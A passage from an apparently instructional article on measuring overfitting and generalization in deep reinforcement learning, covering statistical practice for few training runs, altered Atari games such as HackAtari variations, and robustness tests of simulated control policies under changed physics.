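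Choosing the best checkpoint after training inflates the reported score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) examined an Atari benchmark on which some papers reported the highest score reached during training and others the final score. The algorithm DER appeared to be worse than CURL, whose developers had reported a maximum. When DER was scored the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published result. In a test of generalization, picking the checkpoint with the highest score on held-out levels would inflate that score and shrink the gap, and the levels would no longer be held out because they had been used to select the agent.

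### How many runs, and which tests

Testing whether one particular agent has overfitted takes many test episodes but only one trained network. In Heist, 384 episodes of random play gave a standard error of 0.24, and halving that error would take four times as many episodes. A claim about an algorithm or network design also requires many separately trained agents, because training with a different random seed gives a different result.

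Most papers use too few training runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. The median score varied so much between samples that estimating it precisely took 50 to 100 runs. They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which pools the rescaled scores from all games and runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Like the median, it ignores extreme results, but it needs far fewer runs.

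The experimenter should subtract each run's held-out score from its own training score and rescale the difference by game before pooling. Eight games with six runs each give 48 gaps, and the interquartile mean is the average of the middle 24. It leaves out the largest quarter of the gaps, which someone looking for overfitting most needs to see. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use the ordinary mean because they similarly want a measure that includes an algorithm's worst results. Printing the gap for every game beside the pooled figure avoids the problem.

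Agarwal and colleagues also reanalysed six methods on Procgen with ten runs per game. For each claim that a method improved on an earlier one, they estimated the probability that it would beat the earlier method on a randomly chosen game. This probability was only 50% to 70% for many of the claims, and 40% to 50% for one. Small published improvements in generalization therefore warrant caution.

Keshari had only three runs of each design in most games, which gives very rough estimates. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, the 95% confidence interval of the final score extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to have similar scores. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical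 Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, calculated that it takes close to 20 runs per algorithm to detect a difference of one standard deviation 80% of the time.

Researchers often compute the interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the runs with replacement thousands of times and measuring how much the average varies. These intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found them reliable from about ten runs per game, while Jordan and colleagues needed 50 to 100 or more. Jordan and colleagues set a harder test, requiring the intervals for eight algorithms to be right at once, and they didn't have 26 games to pool as Agarwal and colleagues did. To compare two averages, Colas and colleagues advise against a bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs and recommend Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both groups vary equally. Keshari used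 Welch's test for the comparisons with the floor and bootstrapped the intervals for the gaps, but warned that intervals from six runs may understate the uncertainty.

An interval around an average also doesn't show how much the agents differ from one another. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times on a task of swinging up a pendulum. About 30% of the runs failed, and all of these fell outside a band of one standard deviation around the average. In Keshari's BigFish results, the IMPALA agents averaged 2.10 on training levels and the FPN agents 6.70, so the pooled average of 4.40 describes neither group. With six runs, the simplest solution is to plot all six.

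Testing several games raises the chance of a false alarm. With eight games and a 5% threshold, the probability of at least one is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about a third. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here giving 0.00625. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) calls it the simplest solution. Keshari used Holm's version, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and misses fewer real effects.

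The choice of test changed one of Keshari's counts. Under a rough rule, greedy play was at or below the floor in three games. Under Welch's test with Holm's correction, it was significantly below the floor in two, Miner and Heist, and the results for BigFish and BossFight became inconclusive. Keshari reports choosing the stricter test only after seeing counts from a single draw of levels. Agarwal and colleagues prefer reporting intervals to declaring results significant, because a trivial difference becomes significant with enough runs. An interval also shows the size of the gap, so it is more useful than a significance test if there is room for only one.

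### A small gap from a weak agent

CoinRun had the smallest gap in Keshari's table, 0.02. The agents solved about 57% of the levels in both sets, not much more than the half that a blind agent solves. Agents with the FPN design scored 4.97 on training levels and 5.10 on new ones, a gap of −0.12, while those with the IMPALA design scored 6.51 and 6.35, a gap of 0.16. Ranking the designs from smallest gap to largest puts the FPN agents first, even though they played no better than blind ones. Their scores could hardly drop on new levels because they had learned so little on the training levels.

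*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* describes a less obvious case, involving methods that create new training levels as the agent learns. Agents trained this way had a small gap between the original training levels and the test levels because they did badly on both. They tended to do well on the generated levels, which differed from the originals and made up most of their training, but the gap didn't include performance on those levels.

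Some papers divide the gap by the training score to make games with different scoring comparable. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this for Procgen and warns that a small gap is not enough to characterize a method. The percentage also has a weakness in games where random play doesn't score zero. Random play scores below zero in FruitBot, and in Heist an agent that learned nothing would still score about half of what Keshari's agents scored in training at 25 million steps.

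Kirk and colleagues argue that the gap matters even when another agent has the higher test score, because benchmark games rarely resemble the setting where an agent will be used. A small gap offers some assurance that the agent won't perform much worse there than in training, and a user might reasonably accept a slightly lower return for that. In Keshari's CoinRun runs, a reader with the same preference would choose the FPN agents unless the training and test scores and the floor were reported with the gap.

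## Testing agents on altered versions of the same game

Most games have no level generator, so experimenters cannot hold out levels for testing. Instead, they usually change the game slightly after training and have the agent play the new version without further learning. A person who can steer a chicken across a busy road will probably still manage it if all the cars turn black. If an agent fails, the cause is harder to identify than with held-out mazes, because the new version may be harder or the change may have removed something the agent relied on.

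### The flavours of Atari games

Many Atari cartridges had built-in modes and difficulty settings, and a combination of the two is called a flavour. The Arcade Learning Environment offers more than one flavour for 48 games, 414 flavours in all. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) proposed using these flavours to test generalization. The games' designers made them decades ago to entertain people, so no researcher could have tailored them to an algorithm. The drawback is that each game has fewer than ten flavours on average.

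Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default flavour of each of four games and tested it on nine other flavours, with sticky actions throughout. For comparison, they trained a DQN from scratch on each of the nine for the same number of frames. All scores are averages over five training runs. The last column, labeled "best action", appears to give the score for repeating whichever single action works best.

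| Game and change | Trained on the default | Trained on this flavour | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*, cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| *Freeway*, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| *Freeway*, the same, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| *Hero*, starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 | 75.8 |
| *Hero*, starts at a later level still | 33.9 | 326.1 | 12.0 |
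| *Breakout*, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| *Space Invaders*, moving shields | 258.9 | 753.6 | 192.6 |
| *Space Invaders*, moving shields and a wider ship | 140.4 | 698.5 | 180.9 |
| *Space Invaders*, hidden aliens | 179.0 | 518.0 | 174.6 |

The *Space Invaders* results are the clearest. DQN scored 698.8 on the default flavour, and new agents trained on two of the altered flavours did about as well, so those two are not much harder to learn. The agents trained on the default scored more than 60% lower on both. On the flavour with the wider ship, they did worse than a player that repeats one action.

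In *Freeway*, the agents scored 31.4 on the default flavour and 15.8 when some cars sped up and slowed down. Farebrother and colleagues say this is the only difference between the two flavours. (Elsewhere they describe the second as a variant of the mode with faster traffic, which would be a bigger change.)

The *Hero* agents reached level 3 and sometimes level 4 of the default game, and the first altered flavour starts at level 5. Level 5 adds few new mechanics, so Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the agents had memorized their paths. Each level has its own maze, so these agents had in effect trained on about four mazes. The agents trained on ten random mazes could barely play a new one either.

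### A weak yardstick

An agent trained from scratch on the test flavour can be a poor guide to what DQN can achieve there, though in theory it sets an upper bound. On the *Freeway* flavour with more and faster traffic, the from-scratch agents averaged 4.8 with a standard deviation of 9.3, which is roughly what one successful run and four failures would give. The chicken earns a point only when it gets all the way across, which an untrained agent rarely manages in heavy traffic. On the harsher flavour, no from-scratch agent learned anything in 50 million frames, so the transferred agent's score of 0.1 appears to match the upper bound. These low scores reflect DQN's difficulty learning from scratch, since agents that started from the default policy and trained for another 50 million frames on the two flavours reached 22.5 and 17.4 respectively.

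Scores also depend on the amount of training. On the *Hero* flavour that starts at level 5, training from scratch gave a score of 1,425 after 50 million frames and 5,027 after 100 million.

### Scores that rise and then fall

Farebrother and colleagues also saved the network every 500,000 frames while it trained on default *Freeway*, and tested each copy on the other flavours. On the two flavours with heavier traffic, the scores first rose along with the default score, then fell while the agent kept refining its play of the default game. On the flavour with changing speeds, the scores levelled off. The other three games showed no such pronounced rise and fall.

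This is the textbook picture of overfitting, but the "best action" scores suggest a less flattering account of what the early agents could do. Repeating one action, presumably moving up, earns 23.0 points in default *Freeway*, and 5.0 and 4.2 in the two heavier flavours. An agent that has learned little except to go up would therefore do moderately well everywhere. The fully trained agents scored 0.2 and 0.1, so what they had learned about default traffic made them worse than that crude habit. They did overfit, but it doesn't follow that they ever had a general skill at dodging cars to lose. (Regularization, a penalty on complexity during training, raised the two scores to 5.8 and 4.4, which is still close to the score for one repeated action.)

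### Making the game easier

Most flavours are harder than the default game, so a lower score on one may only reflect the added difficulty. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore looked for simplifications, meaning changes that leave people's scores the same or raise them. If people score higher on a version where agents' scores collapse, the agents' drop can't be explained by the version being harder for people.

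*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced 50 variations of 16 Atari games, and the set has since grown to more than 224 variations of 33 games. The source code of the original games isn't public, so the researchers overwrite parts of the console's memory while the game runs. In *Freeway*, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Other changes take more investigation. *Pong* stores the position of the computer's paddle in two cells, and changing one of them has no effect because the game overwrites it a moment later.

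The best-known failure also comes from *Pong*. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that agents had learned to use the opponent's paddle to position their own. A saliency map would not have revealed this, because it highlights the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that tracks the ball. To expose the shortcut, the researchers froze the opponent whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This would hardly affect a human player, since the ball behaves as before.

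Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn from pixels, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience on many machines at once. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The table gives scores for two of the algorithms and for human participants, before and after the change.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
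|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*, opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| *Boxing*, player turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| *Breakout*, paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| *Freeway*, cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| *Kangaroo*, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| *Seaquest*, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
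| *Space Invaders*, shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| *Asterix*, player becomes Obelix | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
| *Bank Heist*, two banks become police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers calculate a performance change. With $M$ for the player's score and $R$ for the random floor on the same version,

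$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

A value of −100% means the player does no better than random play on the altered game. In *Pong*, random play scores −20.6 on both versions, and the change is −85% for PPO and −10% for IMPALA.

IMPALA was the most robust of the six algorithms, but it still lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. The others generally lost more. One of IMPALA's ten losses, in *Bowling*, doesn't show in the raw scores. With only the top two pins in play, its score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scored about 90. In *Asterix*, random play scored 219 on the original and 2,063 on the altered version, which evidently awards more points per object, so part of everyone's gain there comes from the change in scoring.

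Scores on a single variation can be misleading. HackAtari has two versions of *Freeway* with stopped cars that differ in where the cars stand. PPO scored 8 on one version and 39 on the other, while IMPALA scored 35 and 11, respectively. If an experimenter had tested only one version, the ranking of the two algorithms would have depended on where the cars stood.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive the objects in the game, for example as a list of positions, instead of the raw screen. Colour changes hardly affected them, as expected of agents that don't rely on colours. The most robust of these agents, which choose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. In *Pong*, two agents that saw masked versions of the screen still beat the frozen opponent by about 12 points, while PPO on raw pixels lost by 15. Most changes to the gameplay still caused large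 drops. Some of the object-based agents had also trained for only 40 million frames, so they had less time to specialize.

### How people did

In the online human comparison, each participant practiced the original version of one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then took a 15-minute test on the original and another on the altered version. The paper's description of the study lists 128 participants after exclusions, out of 160 who finished, but its results list 134, with at least eight per game.

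People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse at *Bank Heist*, where the extra police cars chase the player, and clearly worse at *Ms. Pac-Man* with a new maze. By the formula above, their loss in *Ms. Pac-Man* was about 37%, against 87% for IMPALA and 98% for PPO. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, since most had done slightly worse in the first test than in practice. They also consider that some had settled on a safe route that the new maze no longer allowed, which would be a mild form of overfitting.

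The design favoured the human participants in some ways. They always played the altered game last, so they had more practice by then. In *Freeway*, and perhaps in the other games, the instructions also told them what had changed, while the agents got no such hint. These advantages can't account for gains as large as the fivefold one in *Kangaroo*. But in *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap widely, so it is safe to conclude only that the change did not obviously hurt people's performance.

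The participants were also beginners. They lost at *Pong* by 15 points before the change and by 12 after it. The agents had played 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. People with that much practice on a single version might have learned shortcuts too.

### Easier to play, harder to learn

A change that makes a game easier for people can still be a bad test of an agent. In the first HackAtari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO on the altered games as a useful control. Each agent trained for 10 million frames, and the scores are averages over three runs.

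| Game and change | Original, no change | Trained on original, tested on altered | Trained and tested on altered | Random play on altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*, opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 |
| *Boxing*, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 |
| *Freeway*, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 0 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 135 |
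| *Kangaroo*, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Donkey Kong*, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four rows, PPO learned the altered game about as well as the original, so the low scores in the middle column come from a failure to transfer. In *Kangaroo* and *Donkey Kong*, even agents trained on the altered version scored nothing, although people did very well on both. The player in *Kangaroo* is a mother who has to climb to her joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points as reaching it, so agents learn to punch. Without monkeys, the remaining rewards require a climb that PPO never completed by chance.

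The zero scores in *Kangaroo* show that the agents weren't pursuing the goal the designers had in mind, but are poor evidence of overfitting, because the agents were good at earning points that the altered game no longer offers. A drop in the score from random play is a warning sign in such cases. In Blüml's experiments, that score fell from 70 to 0 in *Seaquest* without enemies, and from 71 to 7.5 in *Frostbite* when the ice floes stood still. These changes made rewards rarer, even though people find the altered games easier.

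### Does failure show memorization?

The failure in *Pong* does not seem to be memorization. Staying level with the other paddle is a general rule that works in every rally the original game can produce, so an agent that follows it would show no generalization gap on fresh games from the same console. The agent relies on a cue that happened to be reliable in training. Similarly, the *Boxing* agents had only seen the player in one colour, and nothing taught them that the colour was irrelevant. The agents never met a frozen opponent or a red boxer in training, and no amount of practice on the original game would have prepared them for either.

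These failures still count as overfitting in the broad sense, but they need a different remedy from the one for stored routes. Training on more games of ordinary *Pong* would not help an agent that tracks the wrong paddle.

A test of memorization should change only the situation and keep the rules and useful cues the same. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) came close to this in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used *Amidar*, a game like *Pac-Man* in which the player scores by walking along each line segment of a grid while avoiding five enemies, and wrote their own copy of it so that they could set up any position.

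They sort the states of a game by how the trained agent could come across them. On-policy states are those it meets when it plays as usual. Off-policy states are reachable by other choices of action, and unreachable states can't occur in the original game at all, however one plays. In every group, the agent generalizes if its estimate $\hat v(s)$ of the return is close to the return $v_\pi(s)$ it actually gets, and if that return is close to the best possible one, $v^*(s)$:

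$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta,$$

where $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small tolerances. (For states outside the usual play, the same conditions apply to the values of actions.) The reason for bothering with unreachable states is practical. An agent may have wandered into any reachable state during training, and someone who receives a finished agent without its training records can't tell which ones.

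The agents used an improved version of DQN, and the game was deterministic, with enemies moving on a fixed schedule. Before play began, Witty and colleagues made one small change to the board. They filled in between one and four segments, started the player on a random square, added a segment, moved an enemy along its path or removed some enemies. Filling in a single segment could cut the reward to about a tenth, although it left the player closer to finishing the level. Random starting squares and filled segments hurt performance the most. The agent mostly stood still, and often died before it had completed one segment.

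They again used an agent trained on the altered version for comparison. It reached 90% of the normal score with random starting squares and 77% with filled segments, so both versions are learnable. It reached only 14% with enemies removed, so a low score on that version is weak evidence of poor generalization.

Memorization explains the *Amidar* failures better than reliance on a misleading cue. Filled segments appear in every game once the player has walked along one, and their meaning never changes, but the agent had never seen this particular combination of board, position and timetable. The network also overestimated the return in every kind of unfamiliar state, while its errors in ordinary play were small and roughly balanced. It did worst in states whose internal representation was furthest from anything in training. Adding 50 random actions to the start of each training episode nearly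 doubled the reward on the altered boards. Training until the score stopped improving gave slightly worse results than stopping earlier. These results come from one game, and the agents trained without sticky actions, so it is unclear how much of the brittleness a noisier training game would have removed.

### Noise in the rules of the game

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) found many cases where training on the test version is not the best preparation for it, although all of these comparisons assume it is. The name comes from tennis, where a player might learn the strokes better indoors than in the wind.

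They built small versions of *PacMan*, *Pong* and *Breakout* and wrote out the probability $p_{ij}$ that an action takes the game from state $i$ to state $j$. They then added random noise $\delta_{ij}$ to each probability and rescaled:

$$T_\delta(s_i, a, s_j) = \frac{|S|\,p_{ij} + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_j \delta_{ij}},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. As a result, things that the rules forbid, such as a ghost jumping to a distant square, now happen occasionally. One group of agents trained and tested in the noisy game. The other trained in the clean game and tested in the noisy one.

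Across 60 variations of the three games, agents trained without noise often outperformed those trained with it. On one *PacMan* grid they did so with both learning algorithms, both ways of exploring and both levels of noise. They also did better in some tests with changed opponents, such as teleporting ghosts. On another *PacMan* grid, the agents trained with noise did better. Bono and colleagues compared which combinations of state and action each group had tried, and found that the noise-trained agents tended to do better where the two groups had tried different combinations. They also report a correlation of 0.43 in *PacMan* between this difference and the reward gap. However, as they define the gap, a positive correlation would mean the opposite, so one of the signs is probably wrong.

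The main results come from tabular learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action. Bono and colleagues put their DQN results in a supplement and list deep reinforcement learning among the questions for later work. A table can't generalize from one state to a similar one, so the agents trained without noise won because they had stored good values for the states that the noise led them into. As in the mazes with sticky actions, a lookup table can pass a noise test if it covers those states.

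## Testing control policies from new starting states and with changed physics

Robot-control tasks have no built-in variants for testing, but an experimenter can change almost anything about them in a physics simulator. To test a trained policy, the experimenter can start the body in an unusual position, push it, or change its mass, strength or friction. Most of the standard tasks run in the MuJoCo simulator. Hopper is a single leg with four rigid parts and three motorized joints, HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with six such joints, and Reacher is a two-part arm that has to touch a target. The agent reads the angles and speeds of the joints and chooses a torque, or twisting force, for every motor (125 times a second in Hopper). Researchers call these tasks continuous control because torques are real numbers.

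### Policies that know one stride

The standard tasks start the body in nearly the same pose every time, and several end the episode as soon as it falls. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, asked how complicated a policy has to be under these conditions. They trained linear policies, which compute each torque as a weighted sum of the observations:

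$$a_t = W s_t + b + \text{noise}$$

Hopper's observation has 11 numbers and its action has 3, so $W$ and $b$ contain only 36 numbers in total. With the noise switched off, linear policies scored at most 14% below the published neural-network results on five of six tasks. On the sixth, Swimmer, they scored 366, compared with the published 131. A slightly richer policy, which first passes the observations through fixed random sine functions, beat the published results on five of the six. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) later introduced an even simpler way to train linear policies that needs no derivatives.

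So few numbers are enough because the tasks require little more than repeating one stride, but even a policy this small can overfit to the states it visits in training. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a simulated walker moved very well when it started upright and close to its normal gait, but a small disturbance made it fall, and it couldn't get up. The swimmer couldn't turn when they changed its heading. They call such policies "trajectory-centric", meaning that the policies work only in the narrow region of states visited in training.

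The researchers then redesigned the tasks. Some episodes started with the walker lying on the ground, and the swimmer started facing in random directions. They removed the rule that ends an episode after a fall and added a reward for behavior such as holding the torso at the right height. They also made some bodies heavier or weaker.

Rajeswaran and colleagues compared three ways of training: with the rule that ends the episode, without that rule but with the usual narrow starts, and with varied starts. No policy was trained with pushes. In the test, a force acted on the hopper or walker for half a second along its direction of movement, or the swimmer's heading changed by up to 90 degrees. Policies trained from varied starts did best, measured by how far each body travelled afterwards. Removing the rule let the agent keep practising after a fall, but this was not enough to match the results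 from varied starts.

A push puts the body into a state that the policy may never have visited, and varied starts help by making such states part of training. The policies that recovered had practised getting up, so the test doesn't show that they could handle situations unlike any in training. (Varied starts also help agents explore, which is a separate use.)

### Random seeds as a training set

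Zhang, Ballas and Pineau applied the idea of held-out levels to control tasks. In these simulators, the seed fixes the starting state and, in some tasks, the position of a target, so an agent trained on one seed begins every episode in the same situation. They trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds, tested them on 100 others, and averaged the results over five runs.

Agents needed far fewer seeds to generalize than in CoinRun. In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, about 10 were enough. In Reacher, PPO showed no clear overfitting. In Thrower, where an arm throws a ball into a box, agents overfitted with one or two seeds and generalized with five or more. When the researchers added four decoy boxes and told the agents which box was correct, the agents still overfitted with 100 seeds. With one seed, the test score in this version rose slightly, then fell as training continued.

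Overfitting also depends on what the agent observes. In Cartpole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, agents that received four numbers (the position and speed of the cart and pole) showed no overfitting, while agents that received screen images did. But the image agents' test scores stayed between 16 and 23 steps however many seeds they trained on, which is roughly what random pushes achieve, so the images may have been too hard to learn from. In another task, the agent uncovered a hidden photograph patch by patch and guessed its label. A gap between training and test performance remained after training on 10,000 pictures, which is clearer evidence that natural images require more varied training data.

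When Zhang, Ballas and Pineau made the network also predict the next state and reward, a gap between training and test performance appeared in Reacher, and the existing gap in Thrower grew.

### Randomized rewards in control tasks

The same study includes a memorization test like the one with random rewards in mazes. The researchers divide the range of one observation, such as the angle of the pole, into three bins. With probability $p$, all rewards the agent earns in a bin are multiplied by a number $\beta$ drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each seed has its own fixed multipliers. The agent trains on the altered rewards and is tested on the original ones.

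In both Cartpole and Thrower, agents with one training seed easily learned the random rewards, but agents with 100 seeds learned the true task instead. In Cartpole, their performance collapsed only at $p = 1$, when every bin had a random multiplier. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau conclude that the network lacked the capacity to memorize 100 sets of random rewards.

There is another possible explanation. A maze's walls tell the agent which maze it is in, but a pole at a certain angle looks the same under every seed. An agent that can't tell the seeds apart can only learn the average reward, and since the average multiplier is 0, that is

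$$\mathbb{E}[r'] = (1-p)\,r + p\,\mathbb{E}[\beta]\,r = (1-p)\,r.$$

The true reward shrinks as $p$ grows but keeps its sign until it reaches zero at $p = 1$. This matches the Cartpole result without any limit on capacity. A randomized-reward test therefore measures memorization only if the observations identify the level.

Cartpole is also an easy task for this test. The reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, so any policy that learns to prolong the episode does well on the original reward. In Thrower, the random multipliers change the average reward of even a random policy, so scores at different values of $p$ are not comparable.

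### Wider starts and noisy sensors

The seed tests draw new situations from the usual narrow range. For a harder test, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau multiplied the starting state by a constant or added random noise to all of the agent's observations. The returns below are for Thrower on 100 test seeds, and less negative is better.

| Training seeds | Usual starting states | Starting states × 20 | Starting states × 100 | Observation noise (variance 0.2) |
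|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −101.1 | −110.3 | −114.8 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −78.4 | −84.8 | −100.0 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.9 | −64.5 | −106.3 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −56.7 | −70.7 | −103.0 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −50.3 | −58.9 | −93.7 |

Starting states 20 times as far from zero lowered the score by less than 4 points in every row. At 100 times as far, the agents with one seed and those with 100 seeds both lost about 9 points. More seeds raised the score at every setting but did not make the agents less sensitive to starting states farther from zero.

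Adding noise is a poor way to identify agents that overfitted. It cut the lead of the 100-seed agents over the one-seed agents from about 50 points to 21, because the better agents had higher scores to begin with and so could drop further. In Acrobot with the same amount of noise, every group scored between −193 and −199, close to the worst possible score of −200.

### Inside and outside the training range

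A body's physical parameters can also vary during training, which allows two tests. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built three versions of each of six control tasks. In the deterministic version D, the parameters keep their default values. In the random version R, every episode draws new values from a range around the default. In the extreme version E, every episode draws values from two bands just outside that range. These are the settings for Hopper.

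| Parameter | D | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

The researchers counted successful episodes, where success in Hopper means walking 20 metres. Returns would have been misleading, since a heavier body uses more energy and so earns less reward for the same walk. They call success on D after training on D "default", and success on R after training on R "interpolation". "Extrapolation" combines three cases in which the test settings differ from the training settings:

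$$\text{Extrapolation} = \left(DR \times DE \times RE\right)^{1/3},$$

where $DE$, for example, is the success rate on E after training on D. The geometric mean is 0 if any of the three is 0.

They compared two plain algorithms, PPO and A2C (a relative of the A3C algorithm from the maze experiments), with two methods designed for generalization. EPOpt trains only on the episodes with the lowest returns, so the policy learns to cope with difficult settings. RL² gives the network a memory that carries over between episodes, so it can infer which body it is controlling. Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks.

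| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Policies trained only on D usually did much worse on R and worse still on E. Plain agents trained on R did fairly well on R. Packer and colleagues conclude that plain algorithms generalize better than the specialized ones.

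The table supports the narrower claim that EPOpt with PPO had the best default and interpolation scores, raising interpolation on Hopper from 40% to 81%. The other specialized agents mostly failed to learn even the default task, so their low scores are weak evidence about generalization. EPOpt runs one round of network updates per 100 episodes, or only 150 rounds in 15,000 episodes, whereas plain A2C updates every 5 to 15 steps. This probably explains why EPOpt worked with PPO, which makes many passes over each batch, but not with A2C. More training might have changed how the methods compared.

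*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) also found that training on varied physics was enough for a simulated walker, but not for a task in which no single fixed response worked in every setting.

### Current control policies

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of this kind. They trained policies with 20 algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness, then froze the policies and tested them under 220 changed conditions. They did five training runs per algorithm and 20 test episodes per condition. For the walking and running bodies, they changed gravity, body shape and motor strength one at a time, by 10% to 40% in either direction.

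Both groups scored lower as the changes grew. On a scale where 0 is roughly random play and 100 is expert play, the robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest level of change and 5.1 at the most severe. Part of that lead may come from unequal training. Two of the robust methods trained for about 5 million steps, while plain PPO trained for 2 million. Another robust method varied the physics by up to 10% during training, which matches the mildest test level.

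That last method, called domain randomization, handled changed dynamics best among the methods that learn by interacting with the simulator. Packer and colleagues also used it when they trained plain algorithms on R, whereas the newer study trained its plain algorithms only on default physics. The two studies therefore agree more than their main results suggest.

Combined changes lowered scores the most. Chen and colleagues tested two of the strongest policies on a hopper with altered friction, mass and motors, noisy torques, occasional pushes and delayed commands, and on a robot arm with similar changes. Both policies scored less than half as much as normal. Delayed commands alone lowered the hopper's score by about two thirds, because it falls when it corrects its balance too late. On a simulated humanoid, the two policies with the highest returns stayed up for the full 20 seconds in only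 about a quarter of episodes when commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

Training on a wider range of physics settings doesn't reliably solve the problem. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained three algorithms on 18 tasks, with default physics and with four increasingly wide ranges. They tested each policy on 15 settings near the default and 15 further away. The two widest training ranges covered all of these settings, yet policies trained on them did not consistently beat policies trained on narrower ranges. In a task that involved spinning an object with a finger, policies trained on the narrowest range did well on the far settings, even though these lay entirely outside that range. Wide ranges make the task harder to learn and leave less practice for each setting. Hamed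 and colleagues tested only the best of their training runs, so typical policies would probably do worse.

Randomization also covers only the parameters the experimenter thought to vary. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid trained with domain randomization stopped walking when its joints became springy, an effect the training simulator did not model. A humanoid trained with the paper's own method, which disturbs the joint torques during training, still walked at a little under half the intended speed.

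Some policies still work when conditions change. *RL-100* (2025) trained real robots and reports an average success rate of 90% across four changed conditions, without retraining. One robot that had learned to pour nuts succeeded in 90% of attempts with water.

### Running the test

To test a control policy, a reader can first run it on new seeds from the usual starting range, keeping the checkpoint and the rule for choosing actions fixed in this and all later tests. A drop in performance here is the ordinary generalization gap. If there is no drop, the reader can then change one quantity at a time, by several amounts in both directions. The sizes below come from the studies above, and factors are relative to the default value.

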